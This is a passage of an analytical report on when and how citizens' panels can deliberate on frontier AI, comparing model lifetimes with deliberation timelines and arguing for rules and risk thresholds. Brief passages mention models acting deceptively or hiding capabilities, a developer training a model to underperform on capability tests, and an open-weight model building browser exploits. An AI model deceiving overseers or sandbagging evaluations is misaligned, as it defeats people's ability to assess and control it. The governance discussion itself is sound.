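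Singh dislikes the "upstream" metaphor for two further reasons. He thinks it makes technological change seem inevitable, because water flows downhill whatever anyone wants. He also says that going further upstream makes no difference "if the stream is polluted", meaning that research may already neglect justice and people's needs. On this view, people invited to discuss the early stages of nanotechnology were invited too late to question the priorities that led governments to fund it.

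The three reasons that Britain's science academies gave for calling nanotechnology upstream in 2004 happened to point the same way. For frontier AI they do not:

| What makes a technology "upstream" | Nanotechnology in 2004 | Frontier AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Many important decisions still to come | Very large commitments already made, with more to come |
| Effects | Mostly hypothetical | Some familiar, others hypothetical |
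| Public awareness | Very low | High |

There is no sensible way to combine these into a single date. Research and use also don't follow one another as neatly as they once seemed to. Lazar recalls that the research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, whereas by 2010 Facebook could deploy a new method of predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. A company can now add a new AI model to existing products through a software update. Users then find new purposes for it, which influence what the company builds next.

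The political conditions for change can also shift independently of the technology. A campaigner told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that there was an opportunity to ask deep questions about new technology while people remembered the GM dispute, and expected it to last no more than three or four years. The campaigner called it "a political opening not a technological one", but said the two coincided. An organiser who timed engagement only by the state of the science would miss an opportunity like this.

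Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon conclude that engagement should be a continuing cycle of discussion rather than a single early event. This fits the way AI develops, but it gives little guidance to an organiser who can fund only one citizens' jury. Their criticism refutes the idea that each technology has one right moment for consultation, but the organiser can still choose a particular decision, such as whether a hospital should buy an AI triage system, and consult people before it is made.

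### Would waiting help?

One way to tell whether a problem comes from timing or design is to imagine the same organisers holding the same exercise five years later. A problem that would disappear comes from timing, but if it would remain, the organisers need to change the exercise.

Waiting would help most with the objection that participants have nothing to judge. Later participants could use the product, talk to people whose work it had changed, and look at evidence of harm. But by then, as Collingridge argued, the technology would be harder to change. Waiting would also settle some of the speculation that worried Nordmann, but organisers of a late exercise can speculate too, and with AI they would probably be tempted to discuss the next model.

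Waiting would do little about division or misuse. Kahan's experiment suggests that people interpret new information through their values, and those values would still differ in five years. A sponsor that wanted only approval would still want it, and might have more to lose from a refusal after investing in the product. Both problems come mainly from how the engagement is designed, and organisers can address them by testing their material, giving up control over the witnesses and committing to a reply. The misleading image of a stream is a different problem, because it affects how people choose when to engage the public.

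Only the lack of experience and part of the problem of speculation are real arguments against asking the public early. They apply to some questions about AI much more than others. A jury could discuss AI tutors in schools now, using evidence from pupils and teachers. It should not be asked whether a system that no outsider has used is safe, but it could still say which uses it would refuse and what evidence it would want before allowing the others.

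## How fast does frontier AI change compared with how long deliberation takes?

The leading AI model has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024. A large citizens' panel takes about three months to deliberate, and its members may wait another year or more for an official reply. A panel assessing a single model will therefore often finish too late. But data centres, and the businesses and public services that rely on AI, change far more slowly than the models, so a panel could report on those in time.

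### How long does a model last?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model. It used these scores to look back at which model led at any given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

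Some of these changes were very small, because Epoch counts any increase in the score, even one well within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to the company's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 points to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. GPT-4's year at the top would still look like an exception.

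The pace does not seem to have slowed since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, fifteen months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch sometimes adjusts old scores, so the difference is approximate. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days that month.

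A model that loses the lead is still available, and many people go on using it. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but still did most of his work with the older Claude Opus 5.5. For public consultation, how long people can use a model matters more than how long it leads. OpenAI's retirement dates give some idea of how long people can use its models, though the dates differ between ChatGPT, which the public uses directly, and the API, through which other organisations build OpenAI's models into their own software.

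| Model | Release | Announced end in ChatGPT | Time in ChatGPT | Announced end in the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 21 months | 14 January 2027 (later versions) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 11 December 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 6 months | None by November 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 months | None by November 2026 |

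The three most recent models in the table were each available in ChatGPT for about six months. GPT-4o lasted much longer, although OpenAI withdrew it for part of that time. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* gives the retirement date for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* gives the one for GPT-5.5. The other retirement dates are from OpenAI's notices.

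Organisations that use the API keep access to a model for longer than chatbot users do. GPT-5 will have been available to them for sixteen months when it shuts down. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model from the API, though it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic will keep Fable 5.2 available until at least November 2027. A hospital that builds software on a frontier model can probably count on it for a year or more, while the model in a patient's chatbot at home may change after six months.

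### How long does an assembly take?

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, a recent large-scale deliberation, ended in November 2026. The Brussels Times reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. AI was only one of their subjects, alongside media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. At the rate Epoch found, the leading model would change about twice during a panel of that length.

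Three months is also only part of the process. Before an assembly can meet, an institution has to commission it, which means agreeing on a question and finding the money. Organisers also have to recruit the members. The members then learn about the subject, discuss it and draft recommendations. Afterwards the institution has to respond, and somebody has to carry out whatever it accepts.

Accounts of public engagement seldom give a date for every step, and they say least about commissioning and recruitment. But the nanotechnology exercises of the 2000s, together with the European panel, give a fair idea of how long the later steps take:

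| Exercise | Meetings | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK | June and July 2005, with 25 hours on nanotechnology | Jurors presented their recommendations in September; two years later they were still waiting for a promised government reply |
| EPSRC healthcare dialogue | Workshops in 2008, before the funding call | EPSRC published the call in June 2008, and had announced grants by 2009 |
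| French national debate | October 2009 to February 2010 | The government responded after well over a year; a compulsory register, which it had already planned, began in 2013 |
| European Citizens' Panel | Three sessions over three months in 2026 | The Commission said the proposals would inform its work on democratic resilience |

The official response and its implementation took longest, except in the EPSRC dialogue, which fed into a decision that the council was about to make anyway. Learning and discussion took less time. NanoJury UK's sessions on nanotechnology would fit into little more than three working days.

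Quicker deliberation would therefore solve only part of the problem. Online methods could shorten the meetings, and a permanent assembly would not need to recruit new members for every question. But if a government takes a year to reply, saving two months on the discussion makes little difference. An organiser who wants a quick result would do better to agree on a response date with the government before the first meeting.

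GPT-5.5 shows how tight the schedule is. Suppose a government had commissioned a panel when OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026. If recruiting members had taken two months, which would be fairly quick, and the panel had then run for three months, it would have reported on 23 September, three weeks before GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT. If the government had then taken a year to respond, its response would have come eleven months after most of the public had lost access to the model.

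The government could have started earlier only if it had known the model was coming. Developers know this in advance, and they consult people before a release. In its launch announcement, OpenAI says it collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 "trusted early-access partners". There was evidently time to consult outsiders before the release, but OpenAI selected them, and it selected people who had a use for the model.

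In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) mentions the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, in Washington state, and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI as attempts to turn public concern into policy. He wants the public to set values and priorities, and experts to work out how to put them into practice. He also says that many consultations held soon after ChatGPT appeared were treated as "nice to have" and kept apart from the main decisions.

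Rose's division of labour makes speed less important, and local bodies also have less reason to respond to each new model. A county cannot tell OpenAI how to train its next model, but it can decide whether its own offices use AI to handle benefit claims. That decision will usually outlast the first model the county uses.

### What is already hard to change?

The Collingridge dilemma treats a technology as one thing that becomes harder to change as it ages. Frontier AI has several layers that age at different rates, and how hard a decision is to reverse depends on which layer it concerns. The order below is a judgement, and people could reasonably disagree about the middle of it. It assumes that whoever wants a change has the authority to make it.

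| Layer, from cheapest to most expensive to reverse | What reversing it takes | What may be left behind |
|---|---|---|
| A model's settings | A software update | Very little |
| Its constitution | New text, and more training | Older models that follow the previous text |
| Training methods | A new model | Products that still run on the old one |
| Statutes | Another vote | Whatever people built or bought to comply |
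| Customers' dependence | New software, new routines and retrained staff | Skills and services that people have already given up |
| Data centres | Closing the buildings or finding another use for them | Most of the money spent |
| Released weights | Nobody can do it | Every copy that people have downloaded |

#### Settings, constitutions and training methods

A developer can change a model's settings, such as its default behaviour or which customers can use it, in days. The dilemma hardly applies to these settings, because a developer can try a change, see what happens and reverse it. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, restored GPT-4o after some paying users complained, and retired it again some months later. The public can usefully comment on settings once people have used the released model.

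A model constitution, a developer's written statement of the values and rules its models are trained to follow, is also easy to revise on paper. Releasebot, a service that collects companies' announcements, reports in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) that OpenAI updated its version, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. But the developer still has to train its models on the new text before their behavior changes, and models already in use may continue to follow the older rules. If a citizens' assembly recommended a change to the constitution, users might not notice any difference until the next model.

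Training methods change less often than new models are released. The Next Web describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If so, OpenAI produced the five releases in between, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, without fully retraining the base model. An assembly that missed one of these releases could still have been in time for the next base model, and that model would probably have mattered more.

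The methods for improving models are also changing. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, reports that much recent progress has come from training models further after the main training run and from giving them more computing power while they work on an answer. A rule based only on the size of the original training run would not account for either.

#### Statutes

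Laws are slow to pass but can be easier to reverse than they look. A legislature can repeal a law with a vote, but it would need a great deal of money and other people's cooperation to remove a data centre. Rose mentions that Colorado has already repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. One state's experience does not show that this is common, and the companies that prepared for the first version will not recover what they spent.

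Xavier discusses what the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly judged rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. He suggests that public institutions review their arrangements for AI on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, and tighten controls automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear. His article reviews other people's research and does not test the proposal. A review every three months would leave almost no time for a citizens' panel, unless the panel advised only on every second or third review.

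#### Customers' dependence

People can come to depend on a model quickly. OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some users said they needed more time to move important work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's manner. When OpenAI later removed the model from ChatGPT for everyone else, business and education customers kept it in their customised chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's help pages.

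Organisations have more to change. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its programming tool, for people signed in through ChatGPT, it told customers to update their default settings, saved configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. It also recommends comparing the old and new models' results on typical requests before switching. This work is tedious but manageable, and OpenAI offers an AI tool to help with it.

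However, all of this helps customers switch models, not stop using AI. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves customised chatbots to the closest newer one, so a business can go through four models in two years while becoming more dependent on AI. Similarly, the school that redesigned its teaching around an AI tutor may change the tutor's model every year with little difficulty, but after five years it may have no teachers who remember how to run the course without the tutor.

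Rapid replacement of models can therefore make the technology look easy to change even as people's habits of using it become entrenched. Those habits are harder to measure than the models, but they are clearly spreading. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models, for tasks ranging from reviewing literature to writing code, almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold.

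Contract renewals are probably the best time to consult the public about dependence on AI, since there is no single day on which that dependence becomes too great. A council that buys an AI system for three years knows well in advance when it will next have to decide, and by then its staff and residents will have experience of the system. Three months is plenty of time for a panel to consider whether to renew.

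#### Data centres

Data centres have several of the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technology, such as high capital costs, and their number is growing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if a region spends nine months deliberating about data centres, companies will be adding capacity about twice as fast at the end as at the start.

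A data centre's owner can switch to a different model, and can use the same chips for medical research or advertising. But the owner has to earn back the cost of the data centre, which gives it a strong reason to keep selling AI of some kind. The useful time to consult residents is before the company signs its construction and electricity contracts. The conflict over data centres is much like the one over Collingridge's power stations, and a citizens' assembly is fast enough to address it.

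The location of data centres also limits who can make decisions about them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A European panel can advise on data centres in Europe and on how Europeans use AI, but most of the equipment is outside European governments' control.

#### Released weights

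A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. A developer that publishes weights can stop releasing new ones, but it can't take back those it has already released. Bergen drew the same distinction for nuclear power, where closing a reactor leaves the waste.

Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The makers of Firefox can deliver their fixes faster, but nobody can withdraw the released weights.

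Developers of open models are also not far behind the leaders. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index in August 2025, when it was the best model in the world. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.4. The margins of error overlap, so the two are best treated as roughly equal. In this case, about eight months after one company released a model it could still withdraw, another made a similarly capable model permanently available.

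The dilemma is most severe at this layer. People learn most about a model after its release, but by then its developer can no longer withdraw it. A panel would have to meet while the model was still private, with only the developer's tests and the record of similar models as evidence. The eight-month gap helps a little, because the public will already have used a closed model of about the same ability.

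### Is consultation simply too slow?

*Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from Arizona State University's Future of Being Human initiative, argues that consultative methods cannot work at the speed AI may reach. An OpenAI system prepared the paper, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it, so it is better treated as a survey of other people's work than as new research.

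The report argues that responsible innovation, the approach that EPSRC adopted after the balloon test, takes time, openness and a willingness to deliberate together. It then imagines applying the approach in AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves while companies and governments race in secret. The report says responsible innovation would be "structurally outmatched" under those conditions.

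The scenario supposes that capabilities jump every month. Some new leaders were barely better than the models they replaced, so a change of leader every seven weeks doesn't mean that capabilities are jumping that often. It also doesn't show whether AI systems are improving themselves, which is what would make the scenario so hard to govern.

Speed is only one of the obstacles the report describes, and much of its evidence concerns the others. It notes that technology companies have cut their ethics teams, that developers ignored a 2023 letter from more than 1,000 experts calling for a pause, and that a new American administration quickly revoked an order requiring companies to share safety tests. In these examples, people with power rejected advice, which they could also do if AI developed slowly. The government did not answer NanoJury UK's members either, even though the technology they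 considered was not moving fast.

The report's alternatives are not obviously faster than a citizens' panel. They include treaties to limit computing power, an international agency to monitor training, licences for the largest training runs, and systems that shut a model down automatically if it exceeds set limits. An automatic shutdown could work within seconds, but a treaty would almost certainly take longer to agree than a panel takes to meet. If slowness alone made consultation useless, it would make most of these proposals useless too. Their advantage over a panel is the power to bind developers after negotiations end.

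Maynard's report reaches a milder conclusion than its rocket comparison suggests. It calls responsible innovation "insufficient alone" rather than obsolete, and argues for broader public involvement and stronger institutions. It also warns that if people wait until the world looks like AI 2027, it may be too late to steer.

That warning is most convincing about decisions that a developer can make in weeks and nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model. A panel commissioned after the announcement would come too late to influence the release. The warning is much less convincing about a three-year contract for AI in a city's schools, because the council chooses the date and could easily wait three months for a panel's answer.

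## Should the public deliberate on individual models or on lasting rules and thresholds?

The public should usually deliberate on rules, because a rule is more likely than a model to still be in use when people reach a verdict on it. But people who discuss a rule without examples can agree on its wording and disagree about what it means, so organisers still need real models to test it on. A rule can also become entrenched before anyone knows how well it works, just as a technology can.

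### How long does a subject have to last?

A verdict is useful only if its subject lasts longer than it takes to reach and apply the verdict. Suppose a citizens' panel starts work on the day a developer releases a model, and that recruitment, deliberation, the official response and its implementation take 40 weeks. That would be quick, since NanoJury UK's members waited more than 40 weeks for a reply alone.

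Suppose a public verdict takes effect 40 weeks after a model's release. If the developer withdraws the model after 24 weeks, the verdict comes 16 weeks too late. If a rule comes into force on the release date and lasts eight years (416 weeks), the verdict informs the remaining 376 weeks, or about 90 per cent of the rule's life.

More generally, if a subject lasts L weeks and the verdict takes D weeks, the verdict can inform a share of 1 − D/L of the subject's life, or none of it if D is greater than L. With D fixed at 40 weeks:

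| Subject | Life | Time left when the verdict takes effect | Share of life informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in a public chatbot | 24 weeks | None | 0% |
| Model that other organisations build into their software | 70 weeks | 30 weeks | 43% |
| Three-year contract for an AI system | 156 weeks | 116 weeks | 74% |
| Eight-year rule | 416 weeks | 376 weeks | 90% |

The 70 weeks is about how long OpenAI planned to keep GPT-5 available through its API. A panel can inform at least half of a subject's life only if the subject lasts at least twice as long as the whole process. Shortening the process from 40 weeks to eight would also help, because the verdict would then inform two-thirds of the chatbot model's life.

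This calculation shows whether a verdict arrives in time, but not whether anyone can act on it. A panel that condemned a model after its weights were published could not recall them, even though the calculation treats published weights as an ideal subject because they never expire. The calculation also assumes that a rule remains sensible for as long as it remains law. If the eight-year rule suits the technology for only two years, the verdict informs about 62 per cent of that useful period, and developers then have to follow an outdated rule for another six years.

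A verdict on a model can also remain relevant after the model is replaced, if the reasons behind it are general. A panel that objects to a chatbot because it encourages teenagers to hide things from their parents has more or less proposed a rule about chatbots and teenagers. The choice between models and rules is therefore partly a choice about how to record the panel's conclusions.

### What could the public deliberate on?

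An Effective Altruism Forum post proposes that assemblies set out values and limit emergency action in advance, then review afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, partly because some details may be dangerous to share. The post bases this division on what each task requires and does not describe a trial of the whole arrangement. Its main example, a French citizens' convention that turned a climate target into specific proposals, supports only the assemblies' role in setting out values.

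Thresholds are another possible subject, and they can refer to outcomes, capabilities or computing power. That gives six subjects, each of which combines questions of value with questions of fact:

| Subject | Question for lay people | Question for specialists | What could make the answer out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and tolerable risk | What chance of serious harm is worth accepting, and for what benefit? | How large are the risk and the benefit? | A change in what people value |
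| Outcome threshold | Which harms count, and how much is too much? | How often does the harm occur, and did AI cause it? | A new kind of harm |
| Capability threshold | Which dangers justify holding a system back? | Can this system do the dangerous task? | Better defences, or new routes to the same harm |
| Computing-power threshold | How much extra scrutiny is worth the cost? | How well does computing power predict danger? | More efficient training |
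| Limits on emergency powers | Who may suspend a system, and for how long? | Is there an emergency? | New institutions or new kinds of emergency |
| Later review | Did officials have good enough reasons, and did they keep within the limits? | What happened? | Very little, because the events are over |

#### Computing power, capabilities and outcomes

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to apply, since a developer can predict early whether a training run will cross it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations to identify general-purpose models that may pose a "systemic risk". But regulators can learn little from computing power about how people will use a model. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, compare a fleet of heavy pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 miles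 an hour with a fleet of small cars that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. A regulator who looked only at size and power would focus on the trucks, even though the small cars are more dangerous.

Frazier and Reddie also warn that such thresholds could commit American states to an approach that adapts poorly when developers get better results from more efficient algorithms. Still, they accept computing power as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly recommend using it as an initial filter, but not as a test of whether a model is safe enough to release. If the threshold only determines which models get a closer look, a citizens' panel has little reason to spend time on it.

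Capability thresholds apply to what a model can do, such as guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's book on AI governance, reports that he favours focusing on capabilities over banning particular techniques, which often have both good and bad uses or do not correspond neatly to any harm. A capability threshold can also cover future models built in a different way.

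However, risk depends on who can use a model, what they want to do and how well prepared their targets are, as well as on what the model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that capability tests are poorly suited to harms that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. For example, a model may rank job applicants unfairly without being unusually capable at anything.

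In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that legislators should focus more on the outcomes they want to achieve or prevent than on attributes such as a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training). He also proposes a citizens' council to choose model constitutions, but his argument about outcomes does not depend on it. That argument fits the lifetime calculation well, because a power cut caused by a cyberattack will still be harmful in eight years, whatever kind of model the attackers use.

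Under outcome rules, people may notice the outcome too late. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that evidence of a crossed threshold may appear only after intervention has become more costly or less effective. A rule that allows a certain number of accidents a year can work for delivery robots, since regulators can tighten it after a bad year. But for an engineered pandemic, they need a limit that applies before the event, based on an estimate of the outcome instead of a count.

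Rules can also apply to companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large frontier developers rather than particular models or uses, mainly so that policymakers and the public can learn more about the risks. Developers have so far outlasted their models by years, so this approach would suit a slow consultation, but it would leave out any small company that built something dangerous.

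#### Emergencies and later review

In an emergency, officials may need to decide about a single model within days. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 16 June, covers both the launch of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its federal suspension. A citizens' panel could not have met in time to advise on the suspension, but it could have decided months earlier what evidence officials need before they suspend a model, how soon they must explain the decision, and when a suspension lapses unless it is renewed.

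A panel could also review the suspension afterwards, even if the developer had withdrawn the model by then. The argument from lifetimes does not apply here, because the panel would be judging the officials' decision, which does not go out of date as a product does. The panel's conclusions could change the limits for the next emergency.

### Which parts are value judgements?

Risk thresholds separate values from measurement fairly clearly. Koessler and colleagues define them as limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but choosing one in a billion rather than one in a million as the limit is a value judgment.

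The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on accidents that kill several people includes a less obvious value judgement, that the permitted probability should fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues give the maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people as 10⁻⁵/N². For ten deaths, N is 1 and the limit is one in 100,000. For a hundred deaths, N is 10 and the limit is one in ten million, which is a hundred times lower.

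A regulator who cared only about the average number of deaths would have set the limit ten times lower. The extra factor of ten reflects a belief that one accident killing a hundred people is worse than ten accidents killing ten each. No measurement can show whether that belief is right, and randomly chosen citizens can judge it as well as a nuclear engineer can.

#### From a public judgement to a test

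For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a citizens' panel decides that no AI system should raise the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 1,000 people by more than one in a million. The process could then work like this:

1. Specialists map the ways in which an AI system could contribute to such an attack.
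2. They estimate that a model able to guide a beginner through every step would raise the yearly chance by five in a million if it had no safeguards.
3. That ability becomes the capability threshold. A developer whose model reaches it must add safeguards that remove at least 80 per cent of the extra risk, which brings it down to one in a million.
4. Testers check whether each new model has the ability and how well its safeguards work.

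The panel supplied the figures of 1,000 deaths and one in a million, while the five in a million came from specialists, who can revise it as they learn more without reconvening the panel. Each new model needs a new test, but the public's judgement still applies.

The division is less clear when specialists are uncertain, as they usually are about AI. Suppose their estimates of the extra risk range from one to 20 in a million. At the low end, developers need no safeguards, while at the high end they need to remove 95 per cent of the risk. Choosing which estimate to plan for means deciding whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues consider this a value judgement, along with how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing risk. A panel that set only the one-in-a-million threshold would leave an important part of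 the decision to the specialists.

Organisers also need to ask what a risk is being compared with. Developers often assess a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow unnoticed. If each of ten successive models adds 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth model leaves the risk about 63 per cent higher than at the start. Panels that considered these models one at a time could approve all ten, while a panel that set a fixed limit would have a better chance of noticing the total increase.

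Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because they do not think risk estimates are reliable enough. There is little data on past incidents, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Officials may therefore be unable to tell whether a model's risk is below the threshold a panel chose, which limits what the panel can achieve today.

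#### Who makes these judgements now?

Developers make most of these judgements themselves, often without saying what they have decided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The scores depend on the researchers' choice of criteria and reflect what companies have written, not what they do, but the policies clearly leave much of the value judgement unstated.

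*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry cannot set risk tolerances alone, and cites a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. The third parties need not be the public. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and mention public consultation as one way to inform them.

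Regulators elsewhere have not always set acceptable levels of risk very carefully, so a citizens' panel would not be replacing a precise science. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. The yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Differences in benefits may explain some of this range, but probably not all.

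Panels would struggle with such tiny probabilities, though, because most people have no feel for the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. Organisers could compare each limit with familiar risks, such as driving, or ask participants to choose between hypothetical situations and have specialists work out what limit their choices imply. Either method gives the organisers some influence over the answer, so they should try more than one method.

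### Why use real models?

Discussing real models helps people understand what they are being asked to decide. Participants in EPSRC's workshops had six medical uses of nanotechnology to compare, rather than the whole field, which helped them give a usable answer. General-purpose AI is at least as broad a subject. Someone who has watched a model book a holiday and then make an expensive mistake will probably have a clearer view of how much independence it should have.

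Abstract rules also hide disagreement. Almost everyone will agree that a developer should not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, because each person can decide what counts as unacceptable. The same person may even hold conflicting views, as people did about whether driverless cars should put their own passengers first. A panel that approved a general principle about saving lives would not have discovered that conflict until someone described a specific case.

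The disagreement then shifts to how to interpret the rule. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on a dispute over OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety policy calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the model had reached the high-risk level but OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI said the group had misread the policy, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had written in the model's safety report that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently over long periods.

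OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But a citizens' panel that approved the original wording would not have known which of two quite different rules it had chosen, and the company bound by the rule was also the one explaining it. The ambiguity also had legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

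Legislators have the same problem. *Law Proofing the Future* describes an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s that forbids people to "exceed authorized access" to a computer. As computers became part of ordinary work, the meaning of those words became very uncertain, even though the wording had hardly changed. People could read them as making it a crime to check personal email against an employer's policy. Federal courts disagreed about this for decades, until the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for personal reasons.

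The panel can still give its verdict on a rule rather than a model. Organisers could give participants a draft rule and several real systems, and ask how the rule should apply to each. If participants agree on the rule but not on how it applies to the systems, they have not finished. If they agree on both, they can publish the examples and their reasons alongside the rule to help officials and judges interpret it. GPT-5.3-Codex would remain a useful example even after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

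If the examples are all current chatbots, participants may write a rule that fits little else. Organisers could test the rule against an older model and a simulated future one. For a few decisions, the public should still deliberate on the individual model, most clearly when the decision is whether to publish a powerful model's weights.

### Does the Collingridge dilemma apply to rules?

The Collingridge dilemma also applies to rules. When legislators write a rule, they can change it easily but do not know how companies will respond. By the time its effects are clear, businesses, jobs and legal expectations depend on it, so it is harder to change.

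Some of those effects come from companies adjusting to the rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies learn to satisfy regulatory categories instead of reducing the harm, and that the effects are often delayed and indirect. A developer might train its model just below a limit on computing power and then improve it by other means, or train it to do badly on a capability test. Regulators cannot fully anticipate such responses, and a panel that meets before the rule takes effect has no evidence of them.

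Rules can become entrenched in several ways. A rule can narrow what regulators look for. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, sees "governance lock-in" in rules that consider only AI's direct environmental effects. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also come to support it if their rivals would struggle to meet it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to extend the AI safety law the company had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told the magazine that this might help prevent a catastrophe but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI's motives are hard to establish, and a stronger law may be a good idea regardless, but the law would be harder to remove if the company now wants it.

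Procedure also makes rules harder to change. American agencies must complete lengthy analysis and consultation, and prepare for lawsuits, before they can revise the detailed rules under a law. *Law Proofing the Future* reports that many therefore avoid revising them. A rule may last eight years because it works, or only because nobody has had time to replace it.

The article recommends relying on general law, such as liability for causing harm, and letting courts apply it to new technology as cases arise. It recommends broad standards over precise rules, because a standard like "reasonable speed" leaves more to later judgement than a speed limit does. This is good advice for harms that courts can compensate, but much less useful for a harm that is irreversible or kills thousands of people, where a lawsuit comes too late. The anti-hacking law is also an awkward example for the article, because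 much of the trouble came from the law's broad wording.

Collingridge's advice to make mistakes with technologies easy to correct also applies to rules. Legislators could put the public's judgement, such as the tolerable chance of a catastrophe, in the law itself, and put the tests and figures that depend on current technology in a schedule that regulators can update. The tests could then change quickly while the public's judgement stayed in place. Regulators could also use these updates to weaken the rule quietly, so they should have to publish each change and the reason for it. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was adapting to new evidence or lowering its standards.

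An expiry date would force somebody to reconsider the rule. It also shortens the rule's life, which seems to count against it in the lifetime calculation, but organisers can avoid this by starting early. If a threshold expires after two years and a panel needs 40 weeks, a panel that starts 40 weeks before the expiry date will have its verdict ready when the next version begins, and its members can look at more than a year of evidence about the present one. For irreversible harms, the old limit should stay in force until its replacement is ready, so that a company cannot escape it by delaying the new one.

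## Have publicly debated rules and thresholds lasted?

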